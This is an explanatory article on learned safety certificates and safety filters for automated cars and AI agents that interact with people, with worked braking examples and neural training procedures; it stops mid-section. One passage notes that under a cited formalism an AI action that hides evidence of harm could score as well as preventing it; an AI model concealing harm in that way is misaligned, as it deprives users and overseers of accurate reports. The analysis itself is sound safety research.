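# Learning safety certificates for systems that include human responses

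## What a safety certificate proves

A safety certificate is a function of a system's state whose properties prove that the system stays safe or stable. Engineers use certificates for automated cars, aircraft, drones and walking robots, where a wrong command can hurt someone. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. The oldest kind of certificate dates from the nineteenth century, and for most of the time since then people worked certificates out by hand. Recently, researchers have trained neural networks to represent certificates, which are then called neural certificates.

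Every safety certificate depends on a model of how the system moves. For a machine operating alone, most of that model comes from physics. But many machines work among people. The safety of an automated car, for example, depends on what the human drivers around it do next, so its model must include a human response model, which describes how people act given the situation and the controller's behaviour.

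### Dynamics and stability

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that specifies its present condition, such as positions and speeds. The input u is what the controller chooses at each moment, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, within the machine's limits. The dynamics, dx/dt = f(x, u), describe how fast the state changes. A controller π picks an input for every state, and substituting u = π(x) gives the closed-loop dynamics dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). The state now determines the input, so each starting state leads to a single path, or trajectory.

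Nobody can simulate every trajectory, because there are infinitely many. A certificate replaces the question about trajectories with a condition on individual states. Lyapunov functions, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, do this for stability, the tendency of a system to settle at a target state x\*. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of neural certificates, give the conditions on such a function V:

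V(x\*) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and dV/dt ≤ 0 under the closed-loop dynamics.

The rate dV/dt is the gradient of V multiplied by f(x, π(x)), so an engineer can compute it at any state without solving for the trajectory. The proof treats V as a kind of energy that never rises, so a trajectory that starts in the region where V is at most c stays there, and this region shrinks towards the target as c approaches zero. If V falls strictly everywhere except at the target, it keeps decreasing towards its minimum of zero, and the state approaches x\*.

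Cruise control is a simple example. Let v be the car's speed, v_d the speed its driver has set, and V = (v − v_d)². A controller that accelerates at −k(v − v_d), for some positive k, makes dV/dt = −2kV, so V shrinks exponentially and the car approaches its set speed from any starting speed. The controller does not account for obstacles, so the car will still hit anything in its path.

### Barrier functions

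Safety in this sense means never entering a forbidden region. The property to prove is forward invariance: a system that starts in a set stays in it for all later time. A barrier function h marks out the set as the states where h ≥ 0, all of which must be permissible, and satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with γ positive. In that case h can fall no faster than a quantity that decays exponentially, so h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which is never negative. The same comparison works for other choices of α. Readers who go to Dawson and colleagues will find the signs reversed, with h ≤ 0 on the safe set and dh/dt ≤ −α(h).

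On the boundary, where h = 0, the inequality reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this boundary condition to work by Mitio Nagumo in the 1940s. Several later methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is too strict. If h measures the gap to the car ahead, for example, a car 200 metres back could never close up. The term α(h) lets h fall quickly deep inside the set but only slowly near the boundary. Conversely, the paper reports that if a controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, then h satisfies the inequality under that controller for some α, so the looser condition need not exclude any such controller.

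Both results need the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. Otherwise, a system can meet Nagumo's condition and still leave the supposedly safe set. For example, if dx/dt = 1 and h = −x³, the set is x ≤ 0. At x = 0 the rate dh/dt = −3x² is zero, which meets the condition, but x keeps increasing and the system leaves the set.

When the inequality also holds outside the set, h rises there and the state moves back towards the set. This helps because sensor noise and small modelling errors can push a real machine slightly outside it.

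### An automated car behind a human driver

Consider an automated car that follows a human driver along a single lane. The gap between them is D, the automated car's speed is v and the human's is v_L. The car can brake at b. The human brakes at some rate a, which by assumption never exceeds b_L, and b_L is at least b. The gap must never fall below a margin d0. Neither vehicle reverses. With u for the automated car's acceleration, the dynamics are

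dD/dt = v_L − v, dv/dt = u, dv_L/dt = −a.

The barrier function is

h = D − d0 − v²/(2b) + v_L²/(2b_L).

Here v²/(2b) is the distance the automated car needs to stop, and v_L²/(2b_L) is the shortest distance in which the human can stop under the assumption. So h is the gap, beyond d0, that would remain if both cars braked to a stop as hard as the model allows. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, derives a safe distance that, with its response time set to zero, equals the gap at which h = 0, apart from the margin d0.

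Differentiating gives dh/dt = (v_L − v) − vu/b − v_La/b_L. Full braking, u = −b, turns the middle term into +v, which cancels the −v, and leaves

dh/dt = v_L(1 − a/b_L).

While the human is moving, this is non-negative exactly when a ≤ b_L. Once the human has stopped it is zero.

The certified set requires D ≥ d0 as well as h ≥ 0, because a fast leader makes the last term of h large, and h can then be positive at a gap smaller than d0. When the gap is exactly d0, h ≥ 0 implies that v²/b ≤ v_L²/b_L. Because b_L ≥ b, this means v ≤ v_L, so the gap is not closing. Under full braking, the set is forward invariant exactly as long as the human keeps to the bound. If the human exceeds the bound when h = 0, the automated car cannot compensate, because full braking already makes dh/dt as large as possible.

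An example shows how much safety depends on b_L. Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 6 m/s², b_L = 8 m/s² and d0 = 2 m. The boundary h = 0 then lies at a gap of 10.3 m. If the human brakes at 8 m/s², the human's car stops in 25 m and the automated car in 33.3 m, leaving 2 m between them. If the human instead brakes at 10 m/s², h falls by 5 m, and the automated car hits the other at 6 m/s even though it brakes as required throughout. If h had been at least 5 m when the human braked, the same violation would have reduced the margin without causing a collision.

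The example also assumes that the automated car reacts at once. The full formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues includes a response time during which the rear car may still be accelerating. With a half-second delay and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the safe distance in this example, excluding d0, grows from 8.3 m to 22 m.

### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A car that always brakes is safe but never reaches its destination. The designer needs to know which inputs are safe at each moment, so that the car can choose among them to continue its journey. A control barrier function is a barrier function for a system with a control input. At every state in the set, at least one permitted input must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

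Whether a plausible candidate passes this test depends on the machine's limits. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) started from the rule of thumb that a driver should stay 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, which gives h = D − 1.8v. This function works if braking is unlimited. In their simulation the controller kept the required headway, but it required accelerations outside the usual comfort limits, and they had to derive new barrier functions that included the force limits. At the full braking of 6 m/s² used above, the headway function changes at v_L − v + 10.8 metres per second, so a car that reaches the boundary at 20 m/s behind a stationary queue will cross it even at full braking. The stopping-distance function passes because it already includes the braking limit b.

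A control barrier function leads directly to a safety filter, a runtime mechanism that passes a proposed action if it is safe and otherwise changes it. The proposal u_p can come from any source, including a neural network that nobody understands. At each instant the filter solves

minimise |u − u_p|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

For most vehicles and robots, the input enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The constraint is then linear in u, and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution in closed form when the input has no limits. The filter leaves the proposed input unchanged if it meets the constraint. Otherwise, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises h fastest, just far enough to meet the constraint.

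In the car example the filter has to allow for the hardest braking in the human's range, a = b_L. Then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b), and with α(h) = γh the constraint becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

while the car is moving. A stopped car with h = 0 stays stopped. Take γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s. With h = 30 m the limit is +3 m/s², and a request for gentle acceleration goes through. With h = 10 m the car must brake at 3 m/s², and at h = 0 it must brake at the full 6 m/s². A larger γ lets the car follow more closely and makes the filter act later and harder: holding a steady 20 m/s takes h = 20 m when γ is 1, and 10 m when γ is 2. The choice of γ affects comfort and traffic flow. It does not affect the proof.

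Some filters skip the optimisation. They leave the main controller's proposal unchanged until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to a fallback policy, here full braking. Wang and colleagues note that this interferes least in principle, but can make the machine switch back and forth jerkily when the main controller keeps pushing the state towards the edge.

### The safety value function

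The formula for h came from knowing how cars stop. For systems without such a formula, control theory offers a definition that always applies. Let l(x) measure the distance to failure, with negative values once failure has occurred; for the car, l = D − d0. The safety value function V_s(x) is the smallest value l will ever take, starting from x, if the controller keeps that minimum as large as possible. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on filters for robots with learned dynamics, explains that if V_s is negative, the system will fail "despite the best efforts". The states with V_s ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, and a control barrier function may certify only part of it.

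This definition treats the person as an opponent. The controller picks inputs to keep the future minimum of l high, and the human picks actions to lower it. The result holds for every human action within the action bound, which is the set of actions the certificate must cover. In the car example, the controller's best response is always full braking, and the human's most dangerous action is always braking at b_L. The gap is then smallest either now or when both cars have stopped, so V_s is the smaller of D − d0 and h. The set certified above is therefore the largest possible for these dynamics and this action bound.

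In general V_s has to come from computation. With time cut into steps, and x′ for the state that follows x under input u, it satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the value of its successor:

V_s(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V_s(x′) }.

The worst moment is either now or in the future, and the controller can affect only future moments. With a human opponent, a minimum over the human's actions goes inside the maximum over the controller's actions.

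This equation has more than one solution. Any constant below the lowest value of l satisfies it too, so a learning algorithm that repeatedly applies the right-hand side can settle on nonsense. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on safety for humanoid robots, credits Fisac and colleagues with the usual remedy, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the γ in the filter):

V(x) = (1 − γ)l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

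Repeated application now converges to a single solution, which approaches V_s as γ approaches 1. However, discounting introduces a bias. Because l(x) is never smaller than the minimum term, the discounted value is never lower than the true one, so an unsafe state can look safe.

### From hand-made functions to neural networks

The classical way to solve the Bellman equation is to store V_s on a grid. Wang and colleagues did this for a simulated car with five state variables, which took about 159 million grid points. Each further variable multiplies the number of points, and Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. The car-following example has three. Every additional vehicle on the road adds at least a position and a speed, and a person whose intentions or attention matter adds more variables.

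Sum-of-squares programming avoids the grid. It restricts the certificate to polynomials and, instead of requiring an expression to be non-negative everywhere, requires it to be a sum of squared polynomials, which standard optimisation software can check. The result is a proof over a whole region of states. But the dynamics must also be polynomial, and the search is no longer convex when the engineer wants a controller and a certificate together. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of variables grows, because a polynomial of degree four has 35 possible terms in three variables and 1,820 in twelve.

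Hand design avoids these difficulties when the system has a convenient structure, but it often handles limits on the input badly. Wang and colleagues compared several certificates with the grid solution on a simulated race track. One standard hand-built barrier function had a false-safe rate (the rate of labelling unsafe states as safe) of 25.5%, and a car using it as a safety filter finished 68 of 100 trials without a collision. Four learned certificates had false-safe rates between 0 and 1.5% and collision-free rates of 99% or more. The comparison somewhat favors the learned certificates, since the hand-built function did not account for the car's acceleration limits. One learned certificate was also very cautious, labelling safe states as unsafe at a rate of 36.8%.

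Neural networks replaced the older methods because they can represent complicated functions of many variables without anyone choosing the form in advance, and because their size grows far more slowly with the number of variables than a polynomial's does. The older methods came with a proof, but training a network produces a function that approximately satisfies the conditions. That function becomes a certificate only when a separate check succeeds.

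### A theorem about assumed dynamics

Even a flawless check proves only that the system stays in the set if it moves as the model says. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the driving rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues as guaranteeing collision avoidance "as a mathematical theorem", but this guarantee depends on assumptions, some of which concern other people. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that all traffic participants must satisfy the constraints on which the proof depends.

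An engineer can measure the braking limit b on a test track, but b_L depends on an unknown driver and vehicle ahead, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the rear car cannot know it. Raising b_L makes the assumption safer but requires a larger gap. With no bound, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the gap at 20 m/s grows from 10.3 m to 35.3 m, which they regard as incompatible with normal traffic. They propose that regulators fix the value of b_L. This would settle what designers may assume, but not how hard people actually brake.

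People also respond to the machine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a traffic simulator can predict accidents accurately for one driving policy and fail for the next, because the new policy may confuse human drivers in a way the simulator does not model. A human response model has the same problem, since data on how people behave around today's controller may not describe how they will behave around the controller being certified. Anyone who builds or judges such a certificate has to establish which human behaviour the theorem assumes and how much of the guarantee still holds when people behave differently.

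## Putting people into the model

In the car-following example, the engineer does not control a, the rate at which the human ahead brakes. A human response model limits the values a can take. If the model predicts a single action for each state, a certificate is easy to find, but the proof no longer holds after one unexpected action. If the model allows everything a person could physically do, the proof covers any behaviour, but few states qualify as safe.

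### A fixed response rule

The strongest assumption is that people follow a known formula. Traffic researchers, for example, use car-following models, which compute a driver's acceleration from the gap to the car in front and the speeds of the two cars. Substituting such a formula into the dynamics removes the human as a source of uncertainty, so the engineer can compute dh/dt from the state and the controller's input, as for a machine operating alone.

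Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, model an automated car with human drivers ahead of and behind it. The drivers behind need a response model because the automated car can protect them only through the way they react to it. In the examples, they all use the same formula, in which acceleration is a fixed weighted sum of how far the gap, the driver's own speed and the speed of the car in front differ from their values in steady traffic. The safety filter treats the automated car's own distance as a hard constraint and the distances between the human drivers as soft constraints, which it may violate with a penalty. Some simulations use recorded trajectories from real traffic for the vehicle at the front, but the drivers behind always follow the formula.

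A certificate of this kind proves safety for drivers who follow the rule exactly. It needs only a few numbers per driver. It fails when a driver looks at a phone or misjudges a speed, because the model does not include such behavior, and the proof does not show how far drivers can deviate from the rule before the system becomes unsafe.

### A model fitted to data

Drivers differ, so a natural improvement is to estimate the formula from observed behaviour. Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a simulation of five vehicles in one lane, with the automated car in third place. The simulated humans followed the optimal velocity model,

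acceleration = 0.6(V(s) − v) + 0.9(v_ahead − v),

where s is the gap and V(s) is the speed the driver wants at that gap. V(s) is zero up to 5 m and rises smoothly to its maximum at 35 m. The automated car did not know this formula. It learned an approximation,

acceleration ≈ α₁s − α₂v + α₃v_ahead + ζ(s, v, v_ahead),

in which ζ is a neural network that corrects the linear part. The mean squared error of the predicted accelerations was 0.0019, against 0.0024 for recursive least squares, a standard linear method. Those figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.04 and 0.05 m/s².

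A policy trained by reinforcement learning proposed the automated car's acceleration, and a filter corrected it to keep a headway of at least 0.3 seconds, using the barrier function h = s − 0.3v. In one test, the human driver directly ahead braked at different rates and for different lengths of time. The filter made the range of combinations without a collision almost 60% larger than with the learned policy alone. In another test, a driver behind the automated car mistakenly accelerated at 1 m/s² for four seconds. The filter avoided a collision with or without the fitted driver model when this driver was immediately behind the automated car, but only the filter with the model did so when the driver was last in the line.

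So a better driver model can prevent a crash, at least among simulated drivers. These drivers were unusually easy to learn because they followed a smooth formula with the same three inputs as the estimator. The guarantee is also narrower than the title suggests. As in the work of Yu and colleagues, the constraints for the human followers are soft, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the filter improves the followers' safety but does not guarantee it. The constraints also assume that the predicted accelerations are exact. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control*, a successor study by Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), adds error bounds from conformal prediction.

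It is worth seeing where the human enters the automated car's own constraint. For h = s − 0.3v, the rate of change is v_ahead − v − 0.3u, which does not contain the human's acceleration. Like the 1.8-second rule, this headway function ignores the car's braking limit b, so the study adds a second constraint:

u ≤ â + k(v_ahead − v + 0.3b),

where â is the predicted acceleration of the car ahead and k is a positive constant. When the bracket reaches zero, the automated car has to brake at least as hard as the human. If the human brakes harder than b, no permitted input satisfies the constraint.

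Some controllers start without a driver model. In *Safe Optimal Interactions Between Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Li, Cassandras and Xiao (2023) studied a car changing lanes near a human driver. Their controller predicts the human's motion, measures the error in position, heading and speed, and uses that error to correct the prediction and adjust the barrier constraint. This works for both aggressive and hesitant drivers if the sensors accurately measure the error and its rate of change. However, guaranteeing that a safe input will still exist a second later also requires a limit on what the driver may do next.

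Fitted models need recordings of people in the situations the certificate covers. They are least reliable where those recordings are sparse, which includes most emergencies. A model with a low average error can still make the rare large errors that cause collisions. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) also notes that engineers often use simplified human models without properly measuring how well they match real behaviour.

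### A set of allowed actions

The designer can require the certificate to hold for every human action within a range, called the action bound, instead of predicting a single action. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies the driving rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, includes a theorem of this type. The theorem holds whatever the driver in front does, provided they brake no harder than an assumed maximum rate, so that driver need not be attentive, rational or consistent. The designer needs data only on extreme behaviour, but this is rare and therefore hard to estimate.

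Suppose the designer of the automated car assumes that the human can brake no harder than the car, so b = b_L = 6 m/s², and sets the margin d0 to 5 m. Both vehicles travel at 20 m/s. The two stopping distances in h cancel, leaving h = D − d0, so a gap of 5 m lies on the boundary of the certified set. If the human brakes at 6 m/s², both vehicles stop in 33.3 m and the gap stays at 5 m.

Now suppose the human brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. The automated car brakes fully from the same instant but needs 33.3 m to stop and has only 30 m. The gap after t seconds is 5 − t² metres, so the cars collide after 2.2 seconds with a closing speed of 4.5 m/s. The proof is still correct because it covers only human actions within the assumed bound, and this braking exceeds that bound.

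Widening the bound prevents this collision but lengthens the following distance. The last column of the table adds the same half-second response delay, with acceleration of up to 2 m/s².

| Hardest human braking covered | Required gap, no delay | Required gap, half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 5.0 m | 18.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 13.3 m | 27.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 18.3 m | 32.0 m |
| No limit | 38.3 m | 52.0 m |

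Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, made a similar calculation at 25 m/s for a follower that can brake at 0.6g or more (g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s²). The required gap is 26.9 m if the car in front brakes at up to 0.7g, 40.5 m at up to 1g, and 72.4 m if its braking has no limit. If the follower is also on ice, the gap is 727 m. They also found that the original distance formula can miss a collision partway through braking when the follower has the better brakes, which is why the example requires b_L to be at least b.

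Koopman and colleagues expect any particular limit on a car's braking to hold most of the time, but perhaps not always. They note that new tyres, upgraded brakes, low tyre pressure and the strength of the driver's leg can raise a car's maximum braking, and that a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes allow.

### Operating conditions

The action bound is part of the operating conditions, which are the circumstances and behaviour that the designer states as assumptions of the guarantee. Regulators have set some of these bounds. *IEEE's Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), a presentation on a standard for such assumptions from the engineering association IEEE, cites a German regulation that lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the table, this bound corresponds to a gap of 18.3 m, or 32 m with the delay.

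The IEEE 2846 standard sets out a method for making assumptions about other road users. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used it to express reasonably predictable behaviour as numerical bounds on motion. In 2025, IEEE extended the standard to lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2024) gives separate guidance on choosing the values, updating them as a situation develops and validating the choice.

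A single bound for all circumstances is wasteful because the gap needed on an icy hill is longer than necessary on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into small regions and proving safety in each one, using the worst case for that region. The proofs then involve no probabilities, but there is still uncertainty about whether the car has selected the right region. If a ball rolls into the street, for example, the car would switch to a region in which a child is expected to follow. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the distance formula continuously. It ties the automated car's braking limit to the road surface and adds a margin that grows with speed and shrinks as the view ahead improves.

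The bound can also depend on what people expect of the machine. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) models a person who plans for the worst of the robot actions they anticipate. The robot is not given the person's goals, available actions or expectations. The method assumes, among other things, that the person always allows for one cautious robot action, such as braking. The guarantee covers everyone who acts responsibly in this sense, but not a tailgater who leaves the robot no room to brake.

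Designers sometimes treat behaviour outside the bound as a question of blame. Hasuo compares a collision caused by another driver's reckless cut-in with one caused by a comet, because the automated car is not responsible in either case. That may be a sensible rule for liability, but anyone judging the certificate also needs to know how often such collisions will happen.

### A worst-case opponent

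The opponent in the safety value function can choose only actions inside the action bound. The most cautious bound contains every action the person can physically take, so the designer needs to know the person's physical limits but doesn't need behavioural data.

Planning for worst-case human behavior may make the safe set too small to be useful. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a street lined with parked cars. If an automated car assumes that each one hides a child about to run out, traffic stops. *Safety with Agency* (2025) reports that early work on safe human–robot interaction guarded against worst-case human decisions, which can make robots overly conservative, and that some later filters adjust their operating conditions as the robot's uncertainty about the person changes. Excessive caution also lets other drivers push in front of a car they know will yield.

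Even a certificate against this worst-case opponent covers only moves that the model can represent. In the single-lane example, the opponent can brake infinitely hard but cannot cut in from the next lane, because the state has no variable for lateral position.

### A person whose beliefs change

So far, the modeled person has had no memory. But what a machine does or tells someone now affects what that person does later. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends taking a bowl, the child may take a metal one and later put it in the microwave. The chatbot can avoid this danger several steps in advance by specifying a microwave-safe bowl. The paper's formalism extends the safety value function to interactions of this kind.

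It begins with a joint state z = [s, z_AI, z_H]. Here s is the state of the world, z_AI is the AI's internal representation of the interaction, and z_H contains the person's beliefs and intentions. The AI takes an action a_AI, such as writing a sentence, and the person takes an action a_H. Both actions change the world. They also change the person's beliefs, together with anything else the person observes. The AI's internal state follows

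next z_AI = f_AI(z_AI, a_AI, a_H, o_AI),

where o_AI is what the AI observes. The AI has direct access only to z_AI, which implicitly represents a set of world states and a set of human states that the AI considers possible.

The next step is the action bound, which depends on z_AI. A designer can let it cover every possible human action or restrict it to reasonable behaviour, for instance by excluding harmful actions by people who know the consequences. If a child does not know that metal sparks in a microwave, the bound must still include the child putting a metal bowl in one. Changing beliefs therefore affect the certificate, because by giving people information the AI can change which actions it has to guard against.

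The formalism then defines two failure sets. The true failure set contains the combinations of world and human states that violate one of the person's critical needs, for example through injury or financial ruin. Because the AI cannot always observe these states, the analysis uses an inferred failure set, which contains every internal state of the AI in which it judges that a failure may have occurred. The margin l now measures the distance to this inferred set.

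Finally, the AI plays a zero-sum game against a virtual opponent who controls the human. The safety value function has the same meaning as before, but its argument is now the AI's internal state. It satisfies

V_s(z_AI) = max over a_AI, min over a_H in the bound, of min{ l(z_AI), E[V_s(next z_AI)] },

where E is the average over the AI's possible observations. This average weakens the guarantee when observations are random. If one observation leads to a state with value +3 and another, equally likely, leads to a state with value −1, the average is +1, and the equation can rate the present state as safe despite an even chance of reaching a state from which the AI cannot guarantee safety. A strict guarantee would replace the average with the minimum.

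The data requirements are severe because a designer needs records of how people respond to different machine behaviour over several steps, and such records never show people's beliefs directly. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest constructing the action bound by sampling varied human responses from a language model. This can show that some responses are plausible, but a response missing from the samples may still be possible.

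### The filter theorem and its two gaps

The AI's best policy in this game can serve as the fallback policy of a safety filter. In Bajcsy and Fisac's version, a monitor checks whether the fallback could still maintain safety after a proposed action, and the filter replaces actions that fail the check. Under their theorem, if the monitor rates the initial state as safe under the fallback, the AI's internal state never enters the inferred failure set. This holds for any task policy and for every human action inside the bound.

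An action that passes the check leads to a state from which the fallback still works. If the action fails the check, the fallback takes over from the current state, where it works by assumption. Either way, the fallback works from the next state too, so the same argument applies at every step. The fallback need not be optimal, since a poor one only makes the filter intervene more often, but the monitor has to be right every time. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that with learned components, designers will probably have to settle for statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

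The theorem's guarantee holds only while people's actions stay within the assumed bound. A single action outside it ends the guarantee, whether a driver brakes at 8 m/s² or a chatbot's user does something the designer excluded.

The other gap is harm that the AI does not notice. If a chatbot makes a racist remark and does not detect its effect on the user, its internal state stays outside the inferred failure set, so the remark does not count as a violation under the theorem. The inferred guarantee implies a real one only if the true state is always among those the AI considers possible, and the AI counts its internal state as a failure whenever any of those possible states is a failure. Otherwise, an action that hides evidence of harm can score as well as one that prevents it.

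In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built similar filters for language-model agents. They narrowed the second gap by training on failures in the simulated world, such as collisions, instead of the agent's own assessment. But their value function contains no worst-case human. In one experiment, the agent could only give written advice to a simulated driver, played by a fixed language model, and its prompt included the correct action. With the filter giving advice only when it predicted danger, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% for an ordinary simulated driver. For a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The human model is again a fixed response rule, with a language model in place of the formula. Changing the driver's attitude to advice more than doubled the failure rate under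 the same filter.

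## Training the certificate

In the car-following example, knowing how cars stop gave a formula for h. Without such a formula, an engineer can represent h with a neural network and adjust the network's weights until h meets the barrier conditions. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Sample states from the region the certificate should cover.
2. Measure how far h violates each barrier condition at each sample, and combine the violations into one number, the loss.
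3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat until the loss is close to zero.
4. Search for states that still violate a condition, add these counterexamples to the samples and resume training.

Researchers call this training self-supervised, because the conditions supply the training signal and nobody has to label examples by hand.

### The loss

A typical loss for a barrier function has three terms:

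loss = c₁ × average of max(0, m − h) over safe samples
\+ c₂ × average of max(0, m + h) over unsafe samples
\+ c₃ × average of max(0, m − dh/dt − α(h)) over all samples.

The first term penalises values of h below a small margin m at states the designer has labelled safe. The second penalises values above −m at states labelled unsafe, such as collisions. The third penalises any state where h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. Each penalty is zero once h meets its condition by the margin, and the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the relative importance of the terms.

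It is better to label a state safe only if the controller can certainly recover from it, and to leave doubtful states unlabelled, so that only the third term applies to them. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s five metres behind a stationary queue has not crashed yet, but no input can prevent a crash. If the designer labels that state safe, the first and third terms conflict and no network can satisfy both.

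The human response model enters through dh/dt. In the car example,

dh/dt = (∂h/∂D)(v_L − v) + (∂h/∂v)u − (∂h/∂v_L)a.

Physics and the controller determine everything in dh/dt except a, the human's braking. A fitted model gives one value of a for each state. If a is only bounded, training uses the permitted value that makes dh/dt smallest. *Reactive and Safe Road User Simulations using Neural Barrier Certificates* (Meng, Qin and Fan, 2021) estimates dh/dt by comparing h at successive simulation steps, so the loss depends on what the simulated neighbours do between those steps.

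### One training step

Suppose the network is so small that it has a single adjustable weight w:

h = D − 2 − wv² + v_L²/16.

With b = 6 m/s², b_L = 8 m/s² and d0 = 2 m, the correct weight is 1/12, or about 0.083. Training starts at w = 0.05. The controller brakes fully, with α(h) = h, a margin m of zero and c₃ = 1.

The algorithm samples a state in which both cars travel at 10 m/s with a gap of 4 m. The state has no label, so only the third term applies. The network gives h = 3.25 m. If the human brakes at 8 m/s², dh/dt = 6 − 10 = −4, so dh/dt + h is −0.75 and the loss is 0.75. Raising w by a small amount lowers the loss by 20 times that amount, so with a learning rate of 0.001, the first step raises w from 0.05 to 0.07. This reduces h to 1.25 m and the loss to 0.35. A second step raises w to 0.09, which makes h negative and removes the state from the certified set. The state should be removed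 because under full braking by both drivers the gap would shrink to 1.92 m, just below the required 2 m.

Now suppose the human response model predicts a maximum braking of 7 m/s². At w = 0.05, dh/dt becomes −2.75, dh/dt + h becomes +0.5 and the loss is zero, so the sample no longer corrects the weight and the network continues to rate the state as safe. In general, an error in the predicted braking changes dh/dt by that error multiplied by ∂h/∂v_L, the sensitivity of h to the other driver's speed, which is 1.25 here.

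The terms also have to correct one another. If both cars travel at 20 m/s with the same 4 m gap, the third term pushes w down, because h may fall faster when it is larger, and this makes the network more permissive. Unsafe samples push w back up. At the same speeds and a gap of 1 m, the network still gives h = 4 m, which the second term penalises heavily.

### Training the controller

Dawson and colleagues describe two alternatives to the fixed controller in this example. One is to learn a control barrier function without a separate controller. At each sample, the algorithm solves the safety filter's quadratic program but lets the solution violate the constraint by an amount r, with a large penalty on r. The training loss then includes r, so training favours functions for which a permitted safe input exists.

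The other option is to train a second network as the controller, using the same loss to adjust both. The designer can add a reward for doing the task, or a penalty for departing from an expert's actions. Dawson and colleagues credit Chang, Roohi and Gao with first training a controller and a Lyapunov function together, in 2019. Joint training certified a larger region than training a certificate for a fixed controller.

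### Searching for counterexamples

Zero loss means only that h meets the conditions at the sampled states. Between samples, h can change enough to violate them. Dawson and colleagues trained a barrier function on 100,000 sampled states for a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances from another. Those samples are sparse because the satellite's state has six variables, and a grid of that many points would have fewer than seven values per variable.

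Random sampling is also inefficient, because most samples soon satisfy the conditions easily and violations tend to occupy small regions. Step 4 therefore searches for violations directly. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives a solver the conditions as a logical formula, and the solver searches for a state that violates them. It either returns a counterexample for further training or proves that none exists, so the last search formally verifies the certificate.

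In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) use a search that needs less computation but cannot prove that no counterexample exists. They keep a population of candidate states and move them at random, favouring moves that make the violation worse. One training step barely changes h, so the old candidates remain good starting points for the next search. They also choose a form for h that is positive at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state whatever the weights are, so training only has to satisfy the condition on how h changes over time.

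Their algorithm does not need the dynamics in advance. It starts with a policy that is safe but achieves little, collects data inside the certified set, fits a dynamics model, retrains the certificate and improves the policy. In simulated tasks with two to four state variables, it learned without any safety violations, while earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs on a simple pendulum. The guarantee requires the learned model to predict a range of next states that always contains the true one, which is a demanding assumption when the next state depends on a person.

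When the model includes people, a counterexample consists of a state and a human action. The search can find a dangerous combination only if the human action lies inside the action bound.

### Three routes and what they need

The self-supervised loss requires dx/dt at any state the algorithm picks, including states no one has ever recorded. Two other routes have different requirements.

| Route | What it needs | Where human behaviour comes from |
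|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised loss | Known or fitted dynamics | The human response model in dh/dt |
| Reinforcement learning of a safety value function | A simulator in which failures are harmless | Simulated people |
| Safe demonstrations | Logged states and inputs, plus known dynamics | Reactions in the recordings, or a model |

For people, nobody has the equations, and a simulator of people is itself a model that someone has learned or designed.

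### Reinforcement learning of the safety value

Reinforcement learning estimates the safety value function from experience. After each simulated step from x to x′, the algorithm moves its estimate V(x) towards the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation, which Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) introduced. The update uses only observed states and margins, so it does not need the equations of motion.

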